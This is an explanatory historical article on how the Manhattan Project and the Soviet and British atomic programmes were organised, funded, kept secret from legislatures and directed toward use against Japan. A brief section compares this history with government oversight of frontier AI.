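# State control of secret transformative-technology programmes: oversight, secrecy and scientists' dissent

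## What counts as a secret transformative-technology programme?

A secret transformative-technology programme is a government effort to secretly develop a technology that its backers expect to change military, economic or political power on a large scale. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort that built the first atomic bombs. At its height it employed more than 125,000 people, many of whom did not know what they were helping to make.

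Governments have good reason to keep a new weapon secret, because announcing it early may give an enemy the idea. But secrecy also hides the weapon from the legislators, courts and voters who would normally check its cost, dangers and use. Maroni (1989), in *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*, a briefing for the US Congress, called this a natural tension in an open society. Congress has never permanently resolved it.

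Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, defines a transformative technology as one that "changes the shape of human affairs". Nobody can apply that test until the technology has had its effect, but governments impose secrecy based on what they expect, so their expectations are the better criterion. Germany's wartime nuclear project therefore qualifies even though it never came near a bomb. A secret fighter aircraft probably does not, although the Pentagon hid its stealth fighter with much the same secrecy measures.

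### The machinery of secrecy and its checks

Classification is the legal marking of information so that only authorised people may see it. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials choose among three levels according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security. A war plan is Top Secret if its release could cause "exceptionally grave damage", while information whose release could do less harm is Secret or Confidential. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it. Most nuclear-weapon information falls under a separate and stricter legal category, Restricted Data, which makes it secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

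Compartmentalisation limits even people with a security clearance to the information they need for their own tasks. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, top scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, wore white badges that admitted them to lectures on the whole problem. Construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue badges, which did not give them access to these lectures.

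A special access programme is a US classified programme with tighter access and reporting rules than ordinary secrets have. The B-2 stealth bomber was one in the 1980s. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a policy research group, described increasing levels of sensitivity among the Pentagon's programmes. Officials may admit that an acknowledged programme exists, but they must not mention an unacknowledged one, as was once the case with Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket meant for missile defence. The most sensitive are waived programmes, which the law exempts from normal reports to Congress, so the Pentagon may tell only eight senior members of the defence committees about them.

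A black budget is public money for secret activities, hidden in the accounts under vague headings or in classified annexes. Maroni noted that one line in the Air Force's research budget in the 1980s was called BERNIE. "Black budget" is not an official term, and some people count the intelligence agencies in it while others do not, which is one reason published totals for the same year can differ by billions of dollars.

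Oversight is review of a programme by people outside its chain of command who can obtain information and impose consequences. Under *10 USC 119*, for instance, the U.S. Secretary of Defense must send the defence committees a report by 1 March each year that covers each special access programme's purpose, milestones and past cost, along with the money requested. To oversee these programmes, a committee needs both the information in the report and the power to act on it, for example by cutting funds.

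Dissent is objection by people inside a programme to its aims, its secrecy or the use of its product. In June 1945, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory issued the Franck Report, which proposed that the United States demonstrate the atomic bomb before using it in combat. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been central to starting the American effort, organised a separate petition that July.

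### Existence, purpose and design

A government can hide that a programme exists, what it is for, or how its product works, and it can lose one of these secrets while keeping the others.

A programme's very existence can be secret, as it was with the F-117A stealth fighter. Maroni recounts that the Defense Department did not admit the aircraft existed until November 1988, although the press had been writing about such an aircraft for some time and called it the F-19. The B-2 bomber, from the same period, was also a special access programme, but the department openly acknowledged it and kept the details secret.

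A project that needs factories is hard to hide, but its purpose can still be kept secret. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew tens of thousands of workers, so Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, concealed what the plants were for. Many employees learned what they had been working on when they heard the news of Hiroshima on the radio, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Similarly, many of intelligence agencies' most restricted programmes have public names but classified content, as a briefing published by the Federation of American Scientists explains.

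After Hiroshima, the only secret left to protect was the bomb's design. On 12 August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. It left out implosion, which had made the Nagasaki bomb possible by squeezing plutonium with shaped explosives. Ord explains that Groves had commissioned the report because he expected his scientists to scatter after the war and wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what they would be prosecuted for discussing.

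The fact that a technology can be built at all does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Before 1945 no government could be sure that it could build an atomic bomb at a price it could afford. The explosion over Hiroshima removed that doubt but disclosed no design drawings.

### The Manhattan Project from 1939 to 1945

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium nucleus, a process soon named fission. Within weeks, physicists in several countries saw that each split might release neutrons that would split further nuclei, and that such a chain reaction could in principle explode. Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he helped Albert Einstein draft a letter of warning to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, discussed it with him on 11 October and again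 the next morning, and Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the US Energy Department's own history, treats Roosevelt's decision as the first of many that led to the bomb.

Little followed for almost three years, during which the US government spent about $15 million, by Ord's count. When a British committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, the head of the American uranium committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, briefed Roosevelt that October, and Roosevelt approved production of the bomb on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor.

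Roosevelt gave the construction work to the Army in June 1942. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August, with its first office in New York, and put Groves in charge on 17 September. Within four months he had chosen Oak Ridge for uranium, Los Alamos for bomb design and Hanford, in Washington State, for plutonium. A team under Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December. By then the project's military overseers had decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to industrial production.

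Groves pursued two kinds of bomb at once. One used uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is extremely laborious to separate from the common form. The other used plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium. The plutonium bomb suffered a serious setback in July 1944. The simple gun-type design fired one piece of material into another, and impurities in the plutonium would have set off the chain reaction too early. Los Alamos had to reorganise its work around implosion instead.

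Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Harry Truman received a full briefing on the project on 25 April. Germany surrendered on 7 May. At the end of May the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientific advisers, met to consider the weapon's use. Los Alamos tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on 14 August.

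Estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost differ mainly because they stop at different dates. Ord's figure, which includes bomber modifications and crew training, is $1.83 billion to the end of August 1945. That is about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, or nine days of American war spending. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives $1.89 billion to the end of that year. About 80% of the money went to the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and 4% went to Los Alamos, the setting of most films and books about the bomb.

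The usual figure for the Manhattan Project's workforce, 125,310, counts contractors' employees in the peak month of June 1944. Many more people worked on the project in total, because turnover was very high. Construction crews at Hanford lost about a fifth of their workers every month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used the project's hiring records to estimate that roughly half a million people had worked on it by August 1945, or about one American in 250. This is a rough estimate, reconstructed from charts and an assumed average rate of turnover.

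### Four other programmes

The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, set it aside when Germany invaded in 1941, and revived it in 1943 with the help of spies inside the American and British projects. It tested its first bomb in 1949, after an effort that may have involved about 600,000 people.

Britain led in the theory of the bomb in 1941 but could not spare the resources to build one during the war. It sent scientists to join the Manhattan Project and tested its own bomb in 1952.

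The Soviet biological weapons programme was illegal as well as secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, then expanded its work on them, partly behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

In the early 1970s, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ discovered how two parties could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997. American academics published the same idea in 1976, and the US National Security Agency, which had long dominated cryptography, tried for some years to restrict what they could publish.

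These programmes left very different traces, because an atomic bomb needs mines, reactors and a workforce the size of a small city, whereas the British discovery in cryptography needed only a handful of people working on paper.

### What the evidence cannot show

Historians can study only the secret programmes that governments have declassified or that somebody has exposed. The record omits programmes that failed unnoticed or remain hidden today, and it is hard to say in which direction this biases it. Because the known cases include only secrets that came out, they are not evidence that secrets always do.

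Release can also be very slow. The volume of the Manhattan Project's official history that deals with security became public only in 2014, almost seventy years after the war. It disclosed that the project, despite its reputation as a perfectly kept secret, had generated more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood, 2014). Executive Order 13526 normally limits classification to 25 years but exempts key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders have less information about programmes that are still running. The Pentagon has standardised its management of special access programmes since the costly failures of the 1980s and early 1990s, but the Federation of American Scientists judged it "impossible to say" whether the programmes had become more successful.

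The evidence is also lopsided, because the American bomb project is far better documented than any other secret programme. Its records include official histories, monthly accounts, personnel charts and hundreds of memoirs and interviews. Yet the project never took a careful census of its scientists, and Ord can offer only an outside estimate of 6,000 to 10,000. Officials also shaped the story through what they chose to release. Wellerstein argues that early official accounts dwelt on physics because it was the easiest part to declassify, and left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that were harder to reproduce. A general claim about secret programmes may therefore rest on evidence from one country during one war.

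### Why people compare the bomb with AI

Ord gives two main reasons for comparing the atomic bomb with AI. The people who built the bomb knew beforehand that it could matter enormously, as many AI developers now believe of their own work. All five major powers of the Second World War also tried to build one, so one can compare their choices. Ord notes that the cases differ because the world is not on the brink of total war, AI is not in itself a weapon, and companies rather than governments may lead the work. He recommends reading the history for hints and warnings but cautions against using it as a map.

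Since he wrote, the US government has moved closer to the companies. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, would give the government access to new models 30 days before releasing them to anyone else. A classified benchmarking process will determine which models qualify, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order rules out compulsory approval. Some people want to go much further and create a centralised AI project, in which a government directs one main effort to build the most capable systems.

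The comparison with the Manhattan Project probably holds better for some questions than for others. Training a frontier model takes industrial plant on a similar scale, which is hard to hide. But a spy could steal a bomb's design and not the factories that made its fuel, whereas a finished model's weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI system, can be copied like any other file.

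## How did governments organise and pay for secret programmes?

Between 1939 and 1942, responsibility for the American bomb passed from a small advisory committee to a civilian science office and then to the Army. The budget grew enormously, but the group that made policy stayed very small. Congress funded the work, but for most of the war nearly all its members did not know what the money was for. The Soviet Union and Britain organised their own bomb programmes after the war, and both governments had less trouble with their legislatures than the War Department had with Congress.

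### From a committee to an Army command

In October 1939, Roosevelt set up a committee consisting of Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, and two ordnance officers. It depended on the armed forces for money. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for Fermi and Szilard's experiments with graphite and uranium at Columbia University. According to Gosling, private foundations paid for most of the early work in university laboratories.

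Vannevar Bush expected the United States to join the war and wanted the government to organise American science for it. In June 1940, in a meeting of less than ten minutes, he won Roosevelt's approval for a National Defense Research Committee with its own access to funds. The new committee absorbed the Uranium Committee and removed its military officers. Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from membership, which excluded Fermi and Szilard even though the committee was paying for their experiments. He gave Fermi a post the following year. In June 1941 Roosevelt put Bush in charge of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which answered directly to the president. The Uranium Committee became one of its sections, soon called S-1. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, Bush's agency dropped the word "uranium" for security reasons.

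On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to go beyond research without further approval. Roosevelt said he could find the money. He restricted policy to himself and five others: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard. Officials called these five the Top Policy Group. Bush and Conant were helping to decide the future of research that they were also running.

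Historians have trouble reconstructing what this group knew and intended. The Smyth Report (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, available online at the Atomic Archive) warns that written records from the period often left out plutonium, and even the bomb itself, for security reasons.

The Army became involved because the project needed its money. In March 1942 Bush's officials agreed that the Army would pay $53 million of the $85 million they planned to spend over the next year. Bush's agency could sign research contracts but had no experience building factories on the scale required. Roosevelt approved an Army role on 17 June, and two days later Bush replaced the S-1 Section with a smaller S-1 Executive Committee of six members under Conant. The committee supervised research while the Army chose sites and managed construction.

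This division of labour lasted only a few months. By September Bush and Conant thought the Army should run everything, and over the following year it took over the civilian contracts. The S-1 Executive Committee stopped meeting in September 1943, although nobody formally dissolved it.

Groves took command in September 1942 and answered to a new Military Policy Committee. Its members were Bush, with Conant as his alternate, Brigadier General Wilhelm Styer for the Army and Rear Admiral William Purnell for the Navy. Groves later recalled that Stimson had wanted seven or nine members, while he himself had argued for three because a larger committee would be slow. Groves could consult the small committee quickly, but the civilians, Bush and Conant, had promoted the project from early on and were unlikely to question whether it should exist.

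That December Groves, the project's own manager, drafted the report that Bush sent to the president asking for full-scale plants. Roosevelt approved it on 28 December, committing the country to industrial production. The report itemised $500 million of spending, as Gosling notes, but the government eventually spent more than $2 billion.

### What Groves controlled

Wartime factories filled government orders according to priority ratings, so a programme with plenty of money but a poor rating could still wait months for steel or copper. Within days of his appointment to lead the Manhattan Project, Leslie Groves drafted a letter allowing the project to use AAA, the highest rating, and took it to Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board. By Groves's account, Nelson at first refused, but changed his mind when Groves said he would have to tell the president that the board was unwilling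 to support the project.

The Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program* (1947), the project's own history of the subject, confirms that the pace of the work depended heavily on these ratings. The District had to keep seeking better ones because ratings were inflating across the whole war economy. The history also claims that the District took care to disturb other war programmes as little as possible, though on this point the District was judging its own conduct.

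Emergency legislation allowed the Army to negotiate contracts without competitive bids, so Groves could approach the firm he wanted and ask it to start before the design was complete. DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos. Groves used the government's power of compulsory purchase to clear large tracts of land. The Army built a town at Oak Ridge that housed about 75,000 people, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018).

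At first the project controlled only part of its own security. In June 1942 its first district engineer, Colonel James Marshall, set up a section to protect plants, staff and documents, but he relied on the Army's intelligence division for counterintelligence, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The division assigned this work to Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life. By early 1944 Groves had his own counterintelligence detachment and Lansdale had joined his staff.

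Groves now controlled both the spending and who could find out what it bought. This allowed fast decisions, but an auditor or inspector examining his spending would normally have needed his permission to see the evidence.

### Hiding the money

The clearest contemporary account of the funding is the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, which Under Secretary Robert Patterson sent to Stimson on 25 February 1945. Patterson called it "a constant problem" to get the necessary funds from Congress while keeping the secret. The funds had come from the general appropriation for the Army Corps of Engineers and from an account called "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised and which Congress understood to be for speeding up munitions supply.

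Officials partly disclosed the project to the appropriations committees. Patterson wrote that he and General Marshall had testified off the record to the House subcommittee on military appropriations. They mentioned the project "in a general way" and explained that it was why the requests under these two headings were so large. The subcommittee's members therefore knew that something secret and expensive was under way, but the War Department did not tell them what it was.

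By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than officials could comfortably take from other accounts. Officials also feared that Germany was ahead, Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who researched the episode, said in Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. They decided to ask congressional leaders directly for money to build a bomb. In February Stimson, Marshall and Bush met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. In June Stimson and Bush met the Senate's two party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges from the Appropriations Committee.

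That makes seven legislators briefed at the two meetings, not counting members who had picked up rumours or heard about an unnamed secret project in a closed session. The introduction to the Statecraft interview gives eight, and Edmondson says "seven or eight" at one point and "one of the seven" at another. Seven is the better figure because the interview does not name an eighth.

The leaders placed about $800 million under "Expediting Production" in the 1944 military spending bill. This was more than two-fifths of the project's cost through 1945. The committee's report on the bill explained the heading with a paragraph about providing the forces with modern equipment.

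Stimson and his colleagues had asked congressional leaders to hide the money and discourage questions. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had questioned the item, but she could not tell whether the leaders had prevented questions or nobody had noticed it. Those involved took care to leave little on paper. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Rayburn later told a historian that he had caught one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter and had persuaded the reporter not to publish by appealing to his patriotism.

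When Edmondson's article appeared in January 2024, Barton Bernstein, a Stanford historian of nuclear policy, complained that it contained errors and mostly repeated what scholars already knew. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes his criticism at length and agrees with it. However, Patterson's memorandum independently confirms the "Expediting Production" account and refers to Stimson's talk with the Speaker and other leaders "a year or so ago", so the main outline does not rest on Edmondson's research alone.

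Congress passed an appropriation for the atomic bomb, as the US Constitution requires before the government spends money. The executive also consulted leaders of both parties instead of simply diverting the whole sum. But only seven of the 531 members of Congress were briefed before the vote, and the description in the committee's report would have misled even a careful reader. The leaders seem to have consented on behalf of colleagues who could not have known that the bill funded the bomb.

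Later programmes copied the method. Aftergood, of the Federation of American Scientists, says the Manhattan Project pioneered or refined practices such as black budgets and minimal notice to Congress. Edmondson cites the journalist Tim Weiner, whose book *Blank Check* treats the 1944 item as the first black budget. Congress did not create permanent committees to oversee intelligence until the 1970s.

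### Congressman Engel's threat

The rest of Patterson's memorandum is about legislators who had begun to resist. The War Department had struggled to recruit enough workers for the project's sites, and members of Congress heard about the sites from constituents, along with rumours of waste and expensive housing. Patterson reported "a growing restlessness and impatience" at the project's size and at the refusal to tell members anything officially about its nature.

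Senator Harry Truman chaired a special committee, known as the Truman Committee, that looked for waste in war spending. It decided to inspect the Hanford plutonium plant near Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused to allow the visit. Secretary of War Henry Stimson also persuaded Truman to drop his inquiries into the project's expenses, according to the National Constitution Center.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee on military appropriations, often inspected military sites in person, apparently at his own expense. Early in 1944 he insisted on seeing the project straight away, but Patterson talked him out of it "at least for the time being".

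Early in February 1945 the "Expediting Production" account ran short, despite the large sum Congress had put into it the year before. Patterson asked another House subcommittee, which dealt with supplementary requests, for permission to transfer other War Department money into the account. In closed session he told the members that the Manhattan District needed the money, and that the project was highly secret, had been directed by the president and was most important to winning the war. When they asked about the cost, he said the department had already spent $1.2 billion, nearly two-thirds of what it would spend by the end of the year. He declined to answer several other questions, but the subcommittee raised no objection.

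Engel did object, and on 24 February Patterson took Groves to meet him in the office of John Taber, a senior Republican on the Appropriations Committee. Richard Wigglesworth, another Republican member, joined them. Engel had written to Stimson about the project, and Patterson reproached him for dictating the letter to a stenographer. Patterson then described the project in general terms and vouched for it by naming Bush and pointing to the quality of the industrial contractors. Although he supervised one of the project's main accounts, Patterson said that he did not know the nature of the work himself.

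Engel replied that his committee had a duty to ask why the War Department was spending public money. He said he had "gone the limit" and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson found friendly, suggested as a compromise that the department show Engel a rough breakdown of the cost of land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Engel indicated that this might be enough, although he still wanted to visit the site in Tennessee.

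The House was due to debate the subcommittee's report that Wednesday, so Patterson needed Stimson's decision by Tuesday night. He recommended giving Engel the figures, which he believed would satisfy Engel for a while. He also suggested that the congressional leaders pick two senators and two representatives "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to tour the two main installations.

Engel could use the proposed breakdown to check whether the Army had paid too much for houses, but not to learn what the factories made, whether the process worked or whether the country still needed it. He could still have caused serious trouble without a majority, because a speech on the House floor could have drawn public attention to the project. This is probably why Patterson and Groves went to see him in person.

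Engel eventually got his visit. Edmondson says in the Statecraft interview that Roosevelt approved a trip to Oak Ridge for Engel and a few colleagues, and that Truman had to approve it again after Roosevelt's death. Groves later claimed the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson advises caution about some of Groves's claims, and she found no record of what Engel thought.

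### The Soviet Special Committee

The Soviet nuclear project, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, remained small until Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Joseph Stalin signed a decree that set up a Special Committee to direct all work on atomic energy. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, chaired it. Other members included Georgy Malenkov from the party leadership, Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran the state planning agency, Kurchatov, and his fellow physicist Pyotr Kapitsa. A separate body, the First Chief Directorate, managed the mines, factories and institutes under the former munitions commissar Boris Vannikov.

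Like the American programme, the Soviet one had a small committee on top and a single organisation below it that controlled both science and industry. Stalin's decree forbade outside bodies to interfere with the Directorate or request information about its work without special permission. Groves had achieved much the same result through his control of security.

The Soviet committee obtained its resources differently. Voznesensky could write its needs into the economic plan, and Beria could supply prisoners from the labour camps to build the plants. The Supreme Soviet, the country's nominal parliament, approved whatever budget the leadership gave it, so nobody had to disguise the cost from suspicious legislators. At a meeting in January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a grand scale and not to look for cheaper methods.

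### The British decision of January 1947

Clement Attlee became British prime minister in July 1945 and soon placed atomic policy in the hands of a small group of ministers known as GEN 75. The group approved a reactor to make plutonium that December. In October 1946 it considered a plant to enrich uranium. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the president of the Board of Trade, objected to the expense, but Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted that Britain had to have its own bomb whatever it cost.

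On 8 January 1947, Attlee put the formal decision on whether to build a bomb to a different group, GEN 163. Its members were Attlee, Bevin, Herbert Morrison, Lord Addison, A. V. Alexander and John Wilmot, but not Dalton or Cripps. The six ministers approved the work and agreed to special arrangements to keep it secret. The full Cabinet did not discuss the decision.

Parliament learned in May 1948 that Britain was developing atomic weapons, when Alexander, the defence minister, mentioned it in answer to a question. The government included the cost in the Ministry of Supply's budget. It had publicly announced its atomic energy research, so the reactors had a plausible civilian explanation. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that Attlee's government had spent about £100 million without explaining it properly to Parliament.

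Attlee was in one respect more secretive than Roosevelt. He kept the decision from most of his own Cabinet, whereas Roosevelt's advisers briefed the opposition's leaders in Congress before asking for the $800 million.

### Who could have stopped each programme?

Only Stalin could have stopped the Soviet programme. In the autumn of 1945 Kapitsa complained to him about Beria's management and asked to leave. Stalin released him from the committee, and the work continued. It also continued without Beria, whose rivals arrested him in June 1953, after Stalin's death, and moved the programme into a new ministry. Soviet scientists tested a thermonuclear device that August.

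The Cabinet had the formal power to stop the British programme by overruling Attlee, and Parliament could have done so by refusing the Ministry of Supply its money. But Attlee chose who attended the January 1947 meeting, and so avoided another argument with the two ministers who had objected to the cost. An objection from the chancellor in full Cabinet might not have changed the result, given Bevin's support for the bomb, but it would have made Attlee defend the expense to colleagues who had other uses for the money.

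In the United States, the president had the clearest opportunities to stop the atomic bomb project. Roosevelt limited Bush to research in October 1941, and in December 1942 he had to decide whether to build full-scale plants. After that, it seems nobody was required to consider at any set point whether the project should continue. Gosling dates the end of Allied fears about a German bomb to an intelligence mission in 1944, but no formal review followed, even though the project had lost its original justification.

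Congress could legally have cut off the money at any time, but a member who wanted to stop the project would first have had to learn that it existed and then oppose a general munitions fund in the middle of a war. Exposure was a more realistic threat to the project than a vote to end its funding. Engel could have started a public argument, but he could not have used figures for roads and housing to judge whether the bomb was worth its cost.

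As a senator, Truman had agreed to stop asking about the project, and he did not receive a full account of it as vice president. Roosevelt's death gave him the authority to end it. Groves (1945) summarised the programme in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, dated 23 April, two days before Truman's full briefing. Twelve weeks before the first test, Groves estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and predicted that the weapon would shorten the war and save American lives.

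## Who decided how the atomic bomb would be used?

President Truman never signed an order to use the atomic bomb. Between late April and late July 1945, Stimson, Marshall, Groves and two advisory committees settled which cities to attack, when, and whether to warn Japan first. Truman heard the main recommendations and let the plans go ahead. He took direct control on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when he barred further atomic attacks without his personal approval.

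### Plans made before Truman took office

The Military Policy Committee, the small group that supervised Groves, discussed a first target on 5 May 1943, more than two years before a bomb was ready. According to IEER, an American research institute on energy and the environment, its members chose the Japanese fleet at the Pacific island of Truk. A bomb that failed to explode there would sink, and they thought the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it.

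That August, Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on atomic collaboration. It also barred each government from using the bomb against a third country without the other's consent.

The idea of attacking a fleet did not last. Malloy's *‘The Rules of Civilized Warfare’* traces the assumption that the bomb would destroy a city to Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944. The engineers there thought of the bomb mainly as a blast weapon, and blast is most effective against light buildings such as houses. By December 1944 William Parsons, head of the laboratory's ordnance division, was asking only which Japanese city to destroy first.

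Few people outside the project were in a position to disagree about how the bomb would be used. According to a U.S. Army history, strategic planners never considered an atomic weapon, probably because only a handful of senior people knew about it and nobody could guarantee it would work.

### Truman's briefing on 25 April

Only Stimson and Groves briefed the new president. Groves came in by a back door to avoid reporters, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), an annotated collection of declassified documents. He brought the 23-page report he had written two days earlier, and Stimson brought his own three-page paper.

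Groves's report included the plan of operations. He expected the uranium bomb to be ready about 1 August and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Stimson warned that, in the longer term, the United States could not expect to remain the only country with the bomb, and that the weapon might destroy modern civilisation if nobody controlled it.

The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new information in that time. Groves recalled more than a decade later that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. Neither document included options for how to use the bomb, or a request for Truman to decide whether to use it at all.

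### The Target Committee

Groves had already set up a Target Committee, which first met on 27 April. The Army Air Forces supplied five members, including Colonel Paul Tibbets, who later flew the bomb to Hiroshima. The Manhattan Project supplied six, among them the mathematician John von Neumann and the British physicist William Penney.

The Target Committee held its second meeting on 10 and 11 May at Los Alamos, in the office of the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) lists four officers and eight civilians as present. None of them was a diplomat or a specialist on Japan.

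The committee looked for important targets in urban areas more than three miles across. The targets had to be ones that blast could damage effectively and that were likely to remain unbombed until August. This last condition made the damage easier to measure. It also made Tokyo a lower priority, because incendiary raids had already burned most of the city. The members rejected an isolated military target because a crew might miss it and waste the bomb. They also considered the emperor's palace but decided against it.

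By the end of its second meeting, the committee had five candidates: Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama, the arsenal at Kokura, and Niigata. Kyoto ranked near the top partly because the committee thought the people of an intellectual centre would better appreciate what the weapon meant. On 28 May, in Washington, the committee narrowed the list to Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. It advised aiming at the centre of the chosen city and ignoring its factories, which were scattered around the edges.

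National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) lists six options that were under discussion that spring:

- support for an invasion
- a demonstration before observers
- a demonstration against a military target
- an attack on a military target
- an attack on a city after a warning
- an attack on a city without one

Holding the bomb back is not on the list, and neither is offering Japan clearer surrender terms first.

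### Stimson and Marshall intervene

Officials discussed surrender terms separately. On 28 May Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, urged Truman to promise that the Japanese could keep their emperor. Truman asked him to consult the military leaders, and Grew met them the next day in Stimson's office at the Pentagon. Marshall and James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, attended, along with several officials who did not know about the bomb.

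Stimson sympathised with Grew but said the timing was wrong. He wrote in his diary that the meeting had been awkward because he could not mention the bomb, "the real feature which would govern the whole situation", in front of some of those present. Grew recorded only that the group had postponed the statement for undisclosed military reasons.

In *Four Days in May*, Malloy (2009) argues that this postponement separated diplomacy from planning for the bomb at a crucial moment. Stimson later explained that he had feared looking weak during the hard fighting on Okinawa, but Malloy points out that no account from the time gives this reason. The diary is better evidence than Stimson's later explanation, and it suggests that secrecy kept the people who understood Japan from advising on the weapon.

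After the others left, Stimson and Marshall discussed targets while Stimson's deputy John McCloy took notes. Marshall proposed using the bomb first against a purely military target, such as a large naval base. If that did not work, he wanted to name several manufacturing areas and warn their residents to leave. Neither man had yet seen the Target Committee's advice to aim at the middle of a city.

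The next morning Stimson sent for Groves and asked for the committee's report. Groves tried to delay, saying he wanted to show it to Marshall first. By Groves's account, Stimson replied that on this matter he was "the kingpin" and would make the final decision. Stimson refused to let the Air Forces bomb Kyoto because of its history and culture. Groves wrote to the air staff that day that Stimson and Marshall had not approved the three targets, "particularly Kyoto", so they may have had wider objections.

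### The Interim Committee

Stimson had formed the Interim Committee early in May with Truman's approval. He chaired it, and his assistant George Harrison stood in when he was away. The other members were:

- James Byrnes, Truman's personal representative and soon his secretary of state
- Ralph Bard, under secretary of the navy
- William Clayton, an assistant secretary of state
- Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, who had all helped to run wartime science

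The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* describes the committee's task as recommending how to use the weapon and what atomic policy to follow after the war. The official terms of reference that the museum quotes are narrower, covering "temporary war controls", publicity, legislation and postwar research. Only a very broad reading of "temporary war controls" would include the question of whether to bomb a city.

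Groves later said that Stimson had created the committee less to get its advice than to show the public and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made the decision alone. Groves was speaking after the event and disliked outside interference, but his claim fits the short time the committee spent discussing the bomb's use.

On 31 May the committee met all day at the Pentagon with Marshall, Groves and a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. They spent most of the morning on postwar questions, especially what to tell the Soviet Union. Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender, and the group discussed this over lunch. According to Gosling, they objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon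 would lose its shock value. Oppenheimer and Groves maintained that only an attack on real buildings would show what the bomb could do.

Marshall had left by the afternoon, when the committee discussed targets, so if anyone who had heard his proposal put it to the meeting, it was Stimson. The minutes record no reason why Stimson accepted a city as the target after his doubts of the previous two days. He insisted that they could not concentrate on a civilian area, but agreed that the bomb should impress as many inhabitants as possible. Conant suggested a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses. The members generally agreed, and decided against any warning.

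Malloy believes that Groves misled Stimson and Conant by keeping quiet. Groves knew that the Target Committee had advised aiming at the city centre and ignoring the factories, yet he did not correct them when they spoke of hitting a particular plant. The crews later chose their own aiming points, much as the Target Committee had intended.

The committee reconvened on 1 June and met executives from four of the project's contractors. Their evidence strengthened its view that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in the factories needed for a bomb. It then formally advised Stimson to use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, without prior warning. It called the final choice of target essentially a military decision. At the end of the month, Bard changed his mind and favoured a warning.

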